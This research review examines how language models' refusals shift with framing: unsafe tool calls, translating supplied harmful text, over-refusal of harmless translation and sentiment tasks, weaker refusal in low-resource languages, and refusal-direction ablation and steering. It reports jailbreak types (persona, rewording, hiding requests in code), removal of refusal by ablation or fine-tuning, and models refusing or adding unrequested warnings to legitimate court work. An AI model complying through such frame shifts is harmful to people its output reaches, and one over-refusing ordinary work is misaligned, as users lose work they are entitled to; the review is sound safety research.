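Every model made unsafe tool calls for some requests it had refused in chat, which is hard to reconcile with a strict content-bound account of refusal. But these calls were consistently less common than for requests the model had not refused, so a chat refusal carries some information about what the model will do with tools. That would be unexpected if refusal were confined to chat. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often for requests it had refused, whereas the difference for Qwen was small.

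Command-R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low divergence therefore does not mean that it uses tools carefully.

Added pressure raised divergence to 65.7% in Qwen and 34.7% in Mistral, but not in the other three models. A system prompt with safety reminders lowered it in all five, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. The models can evidently refuse more of these actions than they do by default, though a safety prompt may also make them more cautious about tools in general.

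### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. They computed a refusal direction for each model from chat prompts without tools, then measured how strongly the activations pointed along it just before the model began its response. The signal was significantly weaker with tools in four of the five models and hardly changed in the fifth, Llama.

A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five models. The probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one (the AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

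To test whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls, the researchers restored it to its chat level by activation patching. If h is the model's activation with tools, r̂ the refusal direction with length 1, and a the strength of the signal for the matching chat prompt, the patched activation is

$$h' = h + (a - h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

This intervention changes the activation only along the refusal direction. If the weak signal were the only cause of unsafe calls, most of them should disappear, and the model should still make safe tool calls.

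| Model | Unsafe calls undone | Because the model made a safe call | Because it made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

In four of the five models, patching prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, and in all five it worked mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction seems to influence whether a model calls a tool much more than which call it makes.

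Gemma's 90% is weak evidence of an exception because it comes from a small set of unsafe calls, about 13% of 300 prompts. Llama's figures also warrant caution because its unsafe rate was 29% in the main results but 61% in the patching experiment.

A more basic doubt is whether the direction represents refusal. If it does, removing it should make a model refuse less. In chat, removing it reduced refusals in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen's refusal rate rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's rose from 66% to 100% with a slightly adjusted version of the direction. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves responses to harmless prompts mostly unchanged.

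The direction also comes from comparing harmful with benign requests, so it may partly represent harm, as it may in Leong and colleagues' patching experiment. The weaker signal could therefore mean either that models with tools recognise less harm or only that they refuse less.

Making the signal stronger than its chat level also worked poorly. In Qwen, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, but benign tool use also fell, from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones. Milder settings had fewer side effects but left many unsafe calls.

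### Was it the tools or the wording?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the matched triples. The prompts with tools name specific tools, while the chat prompts mention none. A request to use the client profile tool may sound more like routine office work than a request for a client's private details. Tool availability and wording changed together, so the results cannot show that having tools caused the unsafe calls.

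*Mind the GAP* gives some evidence that naming the tool is not the main cause. Half of its prompts named the tools, and the other half described only the goal. With the neutral system prompt, naming the tools made a significant difference for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, which avoided forbidden calls 10 percentage points less often when the prompt named the tool.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* separates the changes more carefully. It takes harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and keeps their text the same while changing the instructions around them. The first condition uses an ordinary assistant without tools. The second adds a system prompt describing an autonomous agent but still provides no tools. The third makes the tools visible but asks for an answer in plain English. The fourth tells the model to use the tools. The table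 gives refusal rates.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent wording only | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
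| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent had little consistent effect on refusal. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for prose, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. The instruction to use the tools accounted for the rest.

The researchers use a judge model to look for refusals in replies without tools, but when the model has tools, they check only whether it called the harmful function. This difference in scoring probably makes the drop in refusals look smaller than it is, because a model that gives a harmful answer in prose or fails to make the call counts as refusing.

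A bigger concern is that in ordinary chat the models also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's benign requests. Some of the refusals that disappeared when the models had tools may therefore have come from a general tendency to refuse this kind of task rather than from detecting harm.

In the same study, a harm detector fitted to activations from ordinary chat could still distinguish harmful from benign requests when the models had tools, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at similar harm scores, the models refused less often with tools than without them. The difference was largest for the third of harmful requests with the lowest harm scores, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. It apparently takes stronger evidence of harm to trigger a refusal when a model has tools.

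Gated refusal predicts this result, although the gate acts more like a raised threshold than a switch. The match isn't perfect, because the frame also affects how models represent harm. The cosine similarity between the harm directions from the two settings was only 0.22 to 0.71, and in the seven models with a standard architecture, the two directions depended on partly different neurons.

Training on prose refusals can also reduce harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with normal answers, none of which involved tools. Harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 61 in Mistral Nemo, and these models still made about 95% or more of the benign calls. The training damaged benign tool use or made the output malfunction in the other four. This is only a pilot with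 a single run per model, but it is evidence that prose refusals can teach a model something about tool use.

### Larger and commercial models

The largest model in either matched comparison is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and it is unclear whether larger models would do better. Telling it to use tools lowered its refusal rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 84 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3 and Gemma 4, however, the refusal rate fell more in the larger model than in the smaller one. Differences in training probably matter more than size at this scale, so extrapolating from these models to frontier models would be risky.

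Among the models Nawal and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of benign ones. They were more selective than most of the open models. Cartagena and Teixeira describe an earlier experiment in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours that the model had refused in chat. However, people had rewritten the prompts to get past refusal, so tools were not the only change.

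*Mind the GAP* provides the best evidence about frontier models here, but its results date from February 2026 and it has no matched chat condition. It shows that commercial models can refuse in prose after making a forbidden call, but not how much of their chat refusal persists when tools become available. Adding that condition would not require access to the models' internals and need not be expensive, since the entire experiment, with more than 17,000 conversations, cost about $120.

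## Translation, summarising and other work on text the user supplies

In the coding and tool experiments, the model itself mostly produced the harmful program or tool call. When someone asks a chat model to translate, summarise or polish a document, the user already has most of the content. The instruction is ordinary, so if refusal depends only on the instruction, nothing will trigger it, whatever the document contains.

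Some studies of refusal change the assistant's task to translation, with a user pasting in a text and asking for it in French. In others, researchers translate a harmful request into Korean or Yoruba and put it to the model directly, which leaves the assistant's task unchanged.

### Harmful text in an ordinary task

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on documents of this kind. They had an uncensored model answer harmful questions and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. These fall into ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence. The researchers combined each answer with nine everyday tasks and ran the classifier on the models' replies. The table gives the share of replies it flagged, averaged over the models.

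| What the task mainly draws on | Replies flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| The supplied text | Translation 51.2%, summarising 40.0%, polishing 31.9% |
| The text and the model's own knowledge | Explanation 35.2%, story writing 32.5%, extension 26.8% |
| The model's own knowledge | Dissemination 14.5%, writing in a given style 9.5%, writing on the text's topic 7.1% |

Qwen3 produced a harmful translation for 95.6% of the texts and Gemini 3 Pro for 61.4%. Across all nine tasks, the rates ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 8B to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate (35.5%) than the much older GPT-4 Turbo (21.7%).

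The category of harmful content mattered about as much as the task. A text with graphic violence led to a harmful reply on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 3.5 for sexual content and 0.9 for hate.

Chu and colleagues think the tasks that rely on the supplied text did worse because safety training mainly suppresses harmful material that comes from the model's own knowledge. They read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a large public set of preference data from Anthropic, and found nothing resembling a translation task. But an older public dataset is weak evidence of how companies train their current models.

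The scoring probably accounts for some of the difference too. Leaving aside refusals that themselves contain harmful text, the flagged share is a product:

$$P(\text{flagged}) = P(\text{does the task}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{does the task})$$

A faithful translation of a flagged text will nearly always be flagged too, so for translation the last factor is close to 1. A model asked for new posts on the same topic can write something mild, which lowers the flagged share without any refusal. The 7.1% for topic writing therefore doesn't mean models refused the other 93%. The classifier is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 81% of a sample of 600 replies.

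In a smaller experiment that held the task constant, six models wrote posts about a fictional character based on 94 hateful texts, using either the supplied text alone or that text and their own knowledge. Restricting the models to the supplied text raised the share of posts that human annotators judged harmful by 32 percentage points in GPT-4 Turbo, 23 in Vicuna, 13 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 in Gemma. The two Llama models produced no harmful posts either way. Chu and colleagues conclude that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text they receive. That may be right, but a model restricted to a hateful text also has no harmless material to add, which could explain the increase.

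### Did the models notice the harm?

In another test with the 94 hateful texts, the researchers told the same six models to check each text for safety before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translation fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. The models' actions matched their own safety judgments in more than 93% of cases, so they generally refused to translate texts they had judged harmful.

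Chu and colleagues describe the models as "unwitting accomplices" that can recognise harmful text but don't always do so. Gated refusal would produce the same behaviour if the models had detected the harm all along and the instruction only prompted them to act on it. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because an instruction to check for safety both directs attention to the harm and hints that refusing is appropriate. In either case, the models were able to judge the texts but didn't reliably use that ability when asked to translate them.

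### Refusing to label or translate a sentence

Models also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless tasks. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B twelve tasks with harmless, alarming-sounding and harmful texts inside them. They counted a refusal of a harmless task as over-refusal even if the text itself was harmful. These are the rates for six of the tasks.

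| Task | Over-refusal | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 36.7% | 49 |
| Sentiment analysis | 27.7% | 47 |
| Finding keywords | 24.0% | 645 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 1.6% | 186 |
| Shuffling the letters | 1.6% | 186 |
| Shuffling the words | 0.5% | 186 |

The mix of texts differed between tasks, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the pattern is hard to explain using only the text or the output. The model refused more than a quarter of the time when asked to label sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, although a one-word answer of this kind could not help anyone do harm. It almost never refused to label parts of speech, which means writing out every word of the text with a grammatical tag. If alarming words alone caused refusal, they should have caused it in both tasks.

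One guess is that translation and sentiment analysis require the model to process a sentence's meaning, whereas labelling and shuffling only require it to handle a string of words. When the model processes the meaning, it may partly respond to the sentence as if it were the user's own question. A sentence such as "How to kill a person?" closely resembles the requests in refusal training, even inside quotation marks.

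In the middle layers, the model's activations also clustered by task, and refused prompts stayed in their task's cluster instead of joining the refused harmful requests. The clustering itself is not surprising, since every prompt for a task shares the same instruction. Maskey and colleagues also measured how much of the variation among refusals from different tasks a single direction captured. In Llama, it captured 79.7% for harmful requests but only 46.9% for over-refusals. The gap was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B (78.9% and 74.6%) and Gemma 3 4B (73.5% and 67.3%), so it may be mostly a feature of Llama.

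Over-refusal of this kind causes trouble for staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, who use language models to draft translations and summaries of criminal cases, which often describe sexual violence in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 of the most severe passages in the court's published rulings. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries, GPT-OSS 20B refused 7.0% and 14.7%, and Qwen3 32B refused none. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it added a content warning to 26.5% of its translations, which a refusal rate would not count.

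Refusals to translate can hinder safety training. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes translating a training set that included harmful requests. Because chat models often refuse to translate unsafe text, the developers used conventional translation software for those examples.

### How much harm does the output add?

Chu and colleagues count translating a harmful text as a failure, while Maskey and colleagues count refusing to translate one as a failure. They disagree partly because their data differ. Many of Maskey's texts are questions or short instructions, and translating a question about making a poisonous gas into French does not explain how to make it. Chu's texts are answers, averaging about 311 tokens.

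But even with an answer, it isn't obvious what a content-bound model should do. A harmful output can mean either one that contains harmful material or one that makes harm more likely. For a source text s and an output y, the added harm is

$$A(y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid s, y] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid s]$$

which is the expected harm when the user has both texts, minus the expected harm when the user has only the source. The two readings give different answers for many ordinary tasks.

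| Task on a harmful text | What the user gains | If harmful output is the test | If added harm is the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment label | One word | Comply | Comply |
| Part-of-speech labels | The same words with tags | Refuse | Comply |
| Translation for a reader of both languages | Some saved time | Refuse | Usually comply |
| Translation of instructions the user can't read | Access to the instructions | Refuse | Refuse if they are dangerous |
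| Extension with missing details | New harmful material | Refuse | Refuse |

Added harm seems the better test because it concerns consequences and not just unpleasant words. A court clerk who reads French and German gains no dangerous ability when a model translates a ruling from one to the other. The translation is almost no evidence about whether the model's refusals depend on the conversational frame, since a model that refused only harmful content would also translate the ruling.

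Translation can add harm. Chu and colleagues give the example of an English text on ways to bully people, which becomes usable in French-speaking communities once a model translates it. They also cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, and the case of a man convicted of supporting al-Qaeda whose activities included translating extremist material into English. Both translations reach people who could not have used the original. A model usually can't tell whether the user is one of those people or intends to pass the text on to them.

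The 51.2% for translation is therefore weak evidence that refusal depends on the conversational frame. None of Chu's ten categories specifically covers weapons, drugs or hacking, where a translation could give the reader a technical ability. Most concern abusive, sexual or violent content, and a small uncensored model wrote the texts.

The extension task is more informative because it asks the model to add something. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in 35.4% of these cases and Qwen3 in 43.3%. However, the harmful extensions averaged 4.8 out of 5 for how closely they followed the supplied text, so many of them may have added little to what the user already had. GPT-5.2 scored lower, at 4.1, which makes its result somewhat more worrying. Researchers would have to score only the new material to test this properly.

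Context about the user can change whether a model refuses. One sentence saying that Llama 3.3 was an assistant at the Swiss court halved its refusal rate on a sample that included many prompts it had previously refused. Explicit permission to reproduce disturbing material, added to a longer description of the task, reduced refusals only moderately. The short sentence is evidence that the reader has a legitimate use for the text, although anyone could write it.

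### The output language matters too

While comparing translation systems in *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) found that an English sentence about an apartment exploding was translated correctly into Polish, but a request to translate it into Czech triggered a content filter. If refusal depended only on harm, the target language should not have mattered. Across all their translations, GPT-3.5 gave 109 empty replies (0.55%) and PaLM-2 gave 23 (0.12%). An empty reply looks more like the work of separate filtering software than a refusal the model had learned to write, so this is only an anecdote about refusal training.

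The Swiss test provides firmer evidence, because Wuhrmann and colleagues prepared every passage in four languages and ran each prompt three times. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of translations into German. GPT-OSS varied less, from 4.4% into English to 9.0% into Italian. Both models also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the disturbing passage than when it was in the output language. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS.

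Three of the four versions of each passage are machine translations, so the wording may be harsher in some languages than in others. Wuhrmann and colleagues held the passage constant when they measured the effect of the instruction, so these differences can't explain that effect. The user gets about the same thing from the translation whichever language the instruction is in. These models' refusals therefore depended on something besides added harm, even though every prompt was an ordinary chat message.

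### Harmful requests in other languages

Asking the harmful question itself in another language usually weakens refusal, though how much varies greatly between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B varied less between languages but still complied with 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba.

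The researchers then asked whether refusals in different languages use the same internal mechanism. They computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it from the model's activations while the model answered requests in the other languages. Compliance rose sharply in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts also worked, bringing compliance close to or above 90% across the languages in three models. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

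The models refuse much less in some languages than in others, which is odd if they share a refusal mechanism across languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes earlier, when the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. They measured how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of request separated, using a score on which higher values mean better separation. Llama scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai. This looks less like gated refusal than the tool results did, because the model's internal signal of harm seems to be weaker in those languages.

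The score is a poor guide to behaviour, though. Llama's separation score was better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet the model complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and very few in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to compact clusters that still separate poorly. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the score alone can't show why refusal fails in a given language.

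### Training refusal in twelve languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) measured how much refusal training in some languages helps in others. They started with two Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Using pairs of replies to harmful requests, they trained the models to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The table gives harmful compliance rates on new requests, averaged over six high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text, such as English and French) and six lower-resource ones, such as Polish and Latvian.

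| Training languages | Training pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

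Training on English examples alone restored most of the refusals in every language. In the 70B model it left clear gaps, including 19.80% compliance in Slovenian, which training on all twelve languages reduced to 1.47%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough, and the 70B results support this. In the 8B model, however, average compliance across all languages was higher after the twelve-language training (3.52%) than after any of the other three, which contradicts their claim that it was the best for both models.

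The twelve-language set also has twelve times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage in the 70B model could come from the extra data rather than the added languages. Both models had learned to refuse before other developers removed the direction, so the English examples may have restored an ability the models already had in the other languages instead of transferring a new one from English.

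Other training studies also find that safety training transfers only partly across languages. In *LASA* (2026), ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests over ten languages from 28.4% to 9.7%, but only from 58% to 45% in Swahili. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training on high-resource languages did not reliably protect other languages unless it also included examples in those languages.

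### The chat template is the same in every language

The language experiments were all run in chat, so the shared refusal direction does not establish that refusal follows meaning and will therefore carry over to any setting.

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is

$$R = g\big(h(x, \ell),\, c\big)$$

where h is how strongly the model registers the harm in request x when someone writes it in language ℓ, c is the frame, and g turns both into a refusal. Wang and colleagues varied ℓ and kept c fixed. Their results tell us about h, and about g inside chat. A model whose g dropped to zero in every other frame would have given exactly the same results.

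This limitation is more serious because they measured the direction at the template tokens just before the reply, where Leong and colleagues found that chat models gather much of the information for a refusal. These tokens are the same for every language, so Llama's include the English word "assistant" even when the request is in Thai. A language-independent direction there is good evidence that requests in different languages feed into the same chat refusal mechanism, but a function body or a field in a data record may not use that mechanism at all.

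The same objection applies to multilingual training, where the training examples and test requests were all chat exchanges. Moving from chat to tool use does change the frame, and the harm directions from the two settings matched only partly.

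## What a model's activations show about harm, refusal and persona

Researchers testing for gated refusal have to separate a model's signal of harm from the step that turns that signal into a refusal. They have tried to do this by measuring and changing activations, and most of their experiments use the same few operations.

### Directions, projection, steering and ablation

A chat model processes each token in a series of layers. After each layer, the token has an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer uses and updates. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If harmful and harmless requests tend to produce activations in different parts of that space, the line between their average activations may correspond to something the model uses.

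Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated this line as a difference in means:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Here x(t) is the activation on request t at one layer and one token position, and each set D contained 128 requests. The researchers calculated r at every layer and every template token after the request. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests without changing the model's other behaviour much.

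The base-model experiments described earlier added this kind of direction to activations (steering) or removed it (ablation). Projection measures how far an activation x points along the direction r, without changing x. It equals x · r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and ablation sets this value to zero. Projection can show that a direction correlates with refusal, while steering and ablation can show that it affects the reply, because they change what the model computes next.

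### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but ablating the refusal direction r at every layer and position largely stopped the refusals. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. With r added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

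Steering may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may only have triggered a refusal, which in training usually comes with a warning about danger. As in the tool experiments, a direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The effect of removing the direction also depended on the model and its system prompt. After a permanent edit with the same effect as ablation, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% under its default one. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). Llama 2's default prompt contains safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference. Text around the request could still keep Llama 2 from complying with most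 harmful requests after the edit.

Later studies found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer and requests for abilities the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising refusal of both harmful and benign prompts. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Ablating the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete and unsupported requests.

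*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites other work that complicates the single-direction account of refusal, including sets of unrelated safety directions and evidence that steering generalises unreliably. One direction can be enough for an experimenter to control refusal, but the model may use more than one.

The style of a refusal is partly separate from the refusal itself. Gemma 2 9B uses different language to decline questions about its system prompt than to decline requests for harmful content. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an intervention after which the model still refused, but in the language it uses to decline harmful requests. This result doesn't show whether the register of the conversation affects the decision to refuse.

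### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that removing the chat template tokens after the user's request made chat models refuse harmful requests significantly less often. Those tokens contain no information about the request, so the researchers asked what the model does at those positions.

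They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the complete request at both positions. For each, they measured whether an activation was closer to the average for harmful requests the model had refused, or to the average for harmless requests it had accepted:

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

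Requests that the model handles correctly cannot show whether s follows harm or refusal, since the two coincide. The informative cases are the mistakes.

| Kind of mistake | Closest group at the last token of the request | Closest group at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

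Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the request, but only activations at the request's final token grouped by harm in every model.

This agrees with the patching experiments of Leong and colleagues, which located much of the refusal decision in the template region. It also suggests how refusal could depend on the conversational frame. If the model represents harm at the user's words but forms the refusal at the chat-format tokens, a prompt without those tokens could still produce the harm signal but not the refusal. However, Zhao and colleagues measured harm inside a user's turn, after a role marker, so their result does not establish that the signal is present outside chat.

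The table could also mean that a model accepts some harmful requests because, by the end of the prompt, it has misclassified them as harmless. The later position would then also group requests by harm, as classified by the model. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection and designed a further experiment to answer it.

### The reply-inversion test

Ordinary steering can't distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, because adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. The reply-inversion test is designed to separate them. After a harmless request, the experimenter adds a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction should make the model answer "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction should lead it to answer "No".

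| Direction added | Reply to a harmless request | Reply when the harm question follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary answer | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refusal | Usually still "No" |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes the model decline. The test is good evidence that the two directions differ, because they have the same effect in one setting and opposite effects in the other.

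The experiment is weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's judgment of the request unchanged. "No" is the correct answer, but it also resembles a refusal, so the refusal direction might push the model towards that word however it judges the request. A reader of the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked what would happen if the model weren't limited to two fixed answers. The reply was that outputs can be mixed, with the model sometimes declining to answer and sometimes saying something like "No".

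The harmfulness result has also been harder to reproduce in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgments and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In a second Llama experiment, which matched the steering strength to that of a random direction, the harmfulness direction reversed no judgments.

Zhao and colleagues report several results that look like gated refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal remained strong. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left its harm signal largely unchanged. The paper's detector, Latent Guard, uses only the harm signal. On persuasive jailbreak prompts given to Qwen 2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text.

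### Training the two signals together

If a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, developers could try to strengthen the link between harmfulness and refusal. In July, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method of the same name, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. The researchers found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. They then measured both signals under three kinds of successful jailbreak.

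- Prompts that gave the model a different persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal active.
- Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Prompts that hid the request in code suppressed both, and their activations lay close to those for benign prompts.

The models complied with the reworded requests even though the refusal direction was active, so activity along that direction does not always lead to refusal. Once the models were writing the harmful replies, both signals were strong again for persona and reworded prompts. This fits the header probes described earlier, which detected harm far into a reply that the model was not refusing.

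HARC rewards a model for showing both signals on harmful prompts. At the chosen layers, the main term is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where p_harm is the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, p_ref is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the template, and m is the level each should reach. On harmless prompts, the loss instead penalises positive values of either. The method applies the same terms to the first 32 tokens of the reply, trains on written refusals, and keeps the model's predictions on benign replies close to the original ones.

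The table compares it with ordinary supervised training on the same harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful compliance is averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal is the rate on XSTest.

| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | Code jailbreak only | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised refusals | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
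| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised refusals | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Supervised training and HARC both made the models safer on average, but supervised training also made them refuse far more safe prompts and left them more vulnerable to the code jailbreak. HARC avoided both side effects, and the models' average scores on general ability tests stayed about the same.

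These results are strong evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence that it works by connecting harm and refusal. The loss adds a term for each signal, and nothing in it makes refusal depend on harm. The supervised baseline also lacked the term that keeps benign replies close to the original model's, which could account for much of the difference in over-refusal. The harm and refusal directions did become more alike in the layers HARC trained, which is some evidence that the connection mattered. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues pursue the same idea by editing weights directly, after finding that the directions for a model's judgment of safety and its decision to answer were nearly unrelated.

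Chua and colleagues explain that HARC helped least against the code jailbreak because it strengthens an existing harm signal, and these prompts produced almost none. Gated refusal does not describe this case well, since the model apparently fails to detect the harm at all. But the jailbreak deliberately hides the request, so the result may not apply to ordinary code completion, where the harmful purpose can be visible. Someone with access to the weights can also undo the repair with about 160 harmful training examples.

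### Does refusal depend on the assistant's persona?

The speaker's role is one part of the conversational frame, and researchers have looked for it in activations too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or pirate, and again as themselves. The assistant axis is the average activation in the default role minus the average over the other roles:

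$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

Something like this axis exists before chat training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models, the models more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists or consultants. In chat models, steering towards the assistant end made persona-based jailbreaks less effective. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions on their own.

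As harm decreased, refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still answered the question, but harmlessly. A model playing an eco-extremist, for example, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

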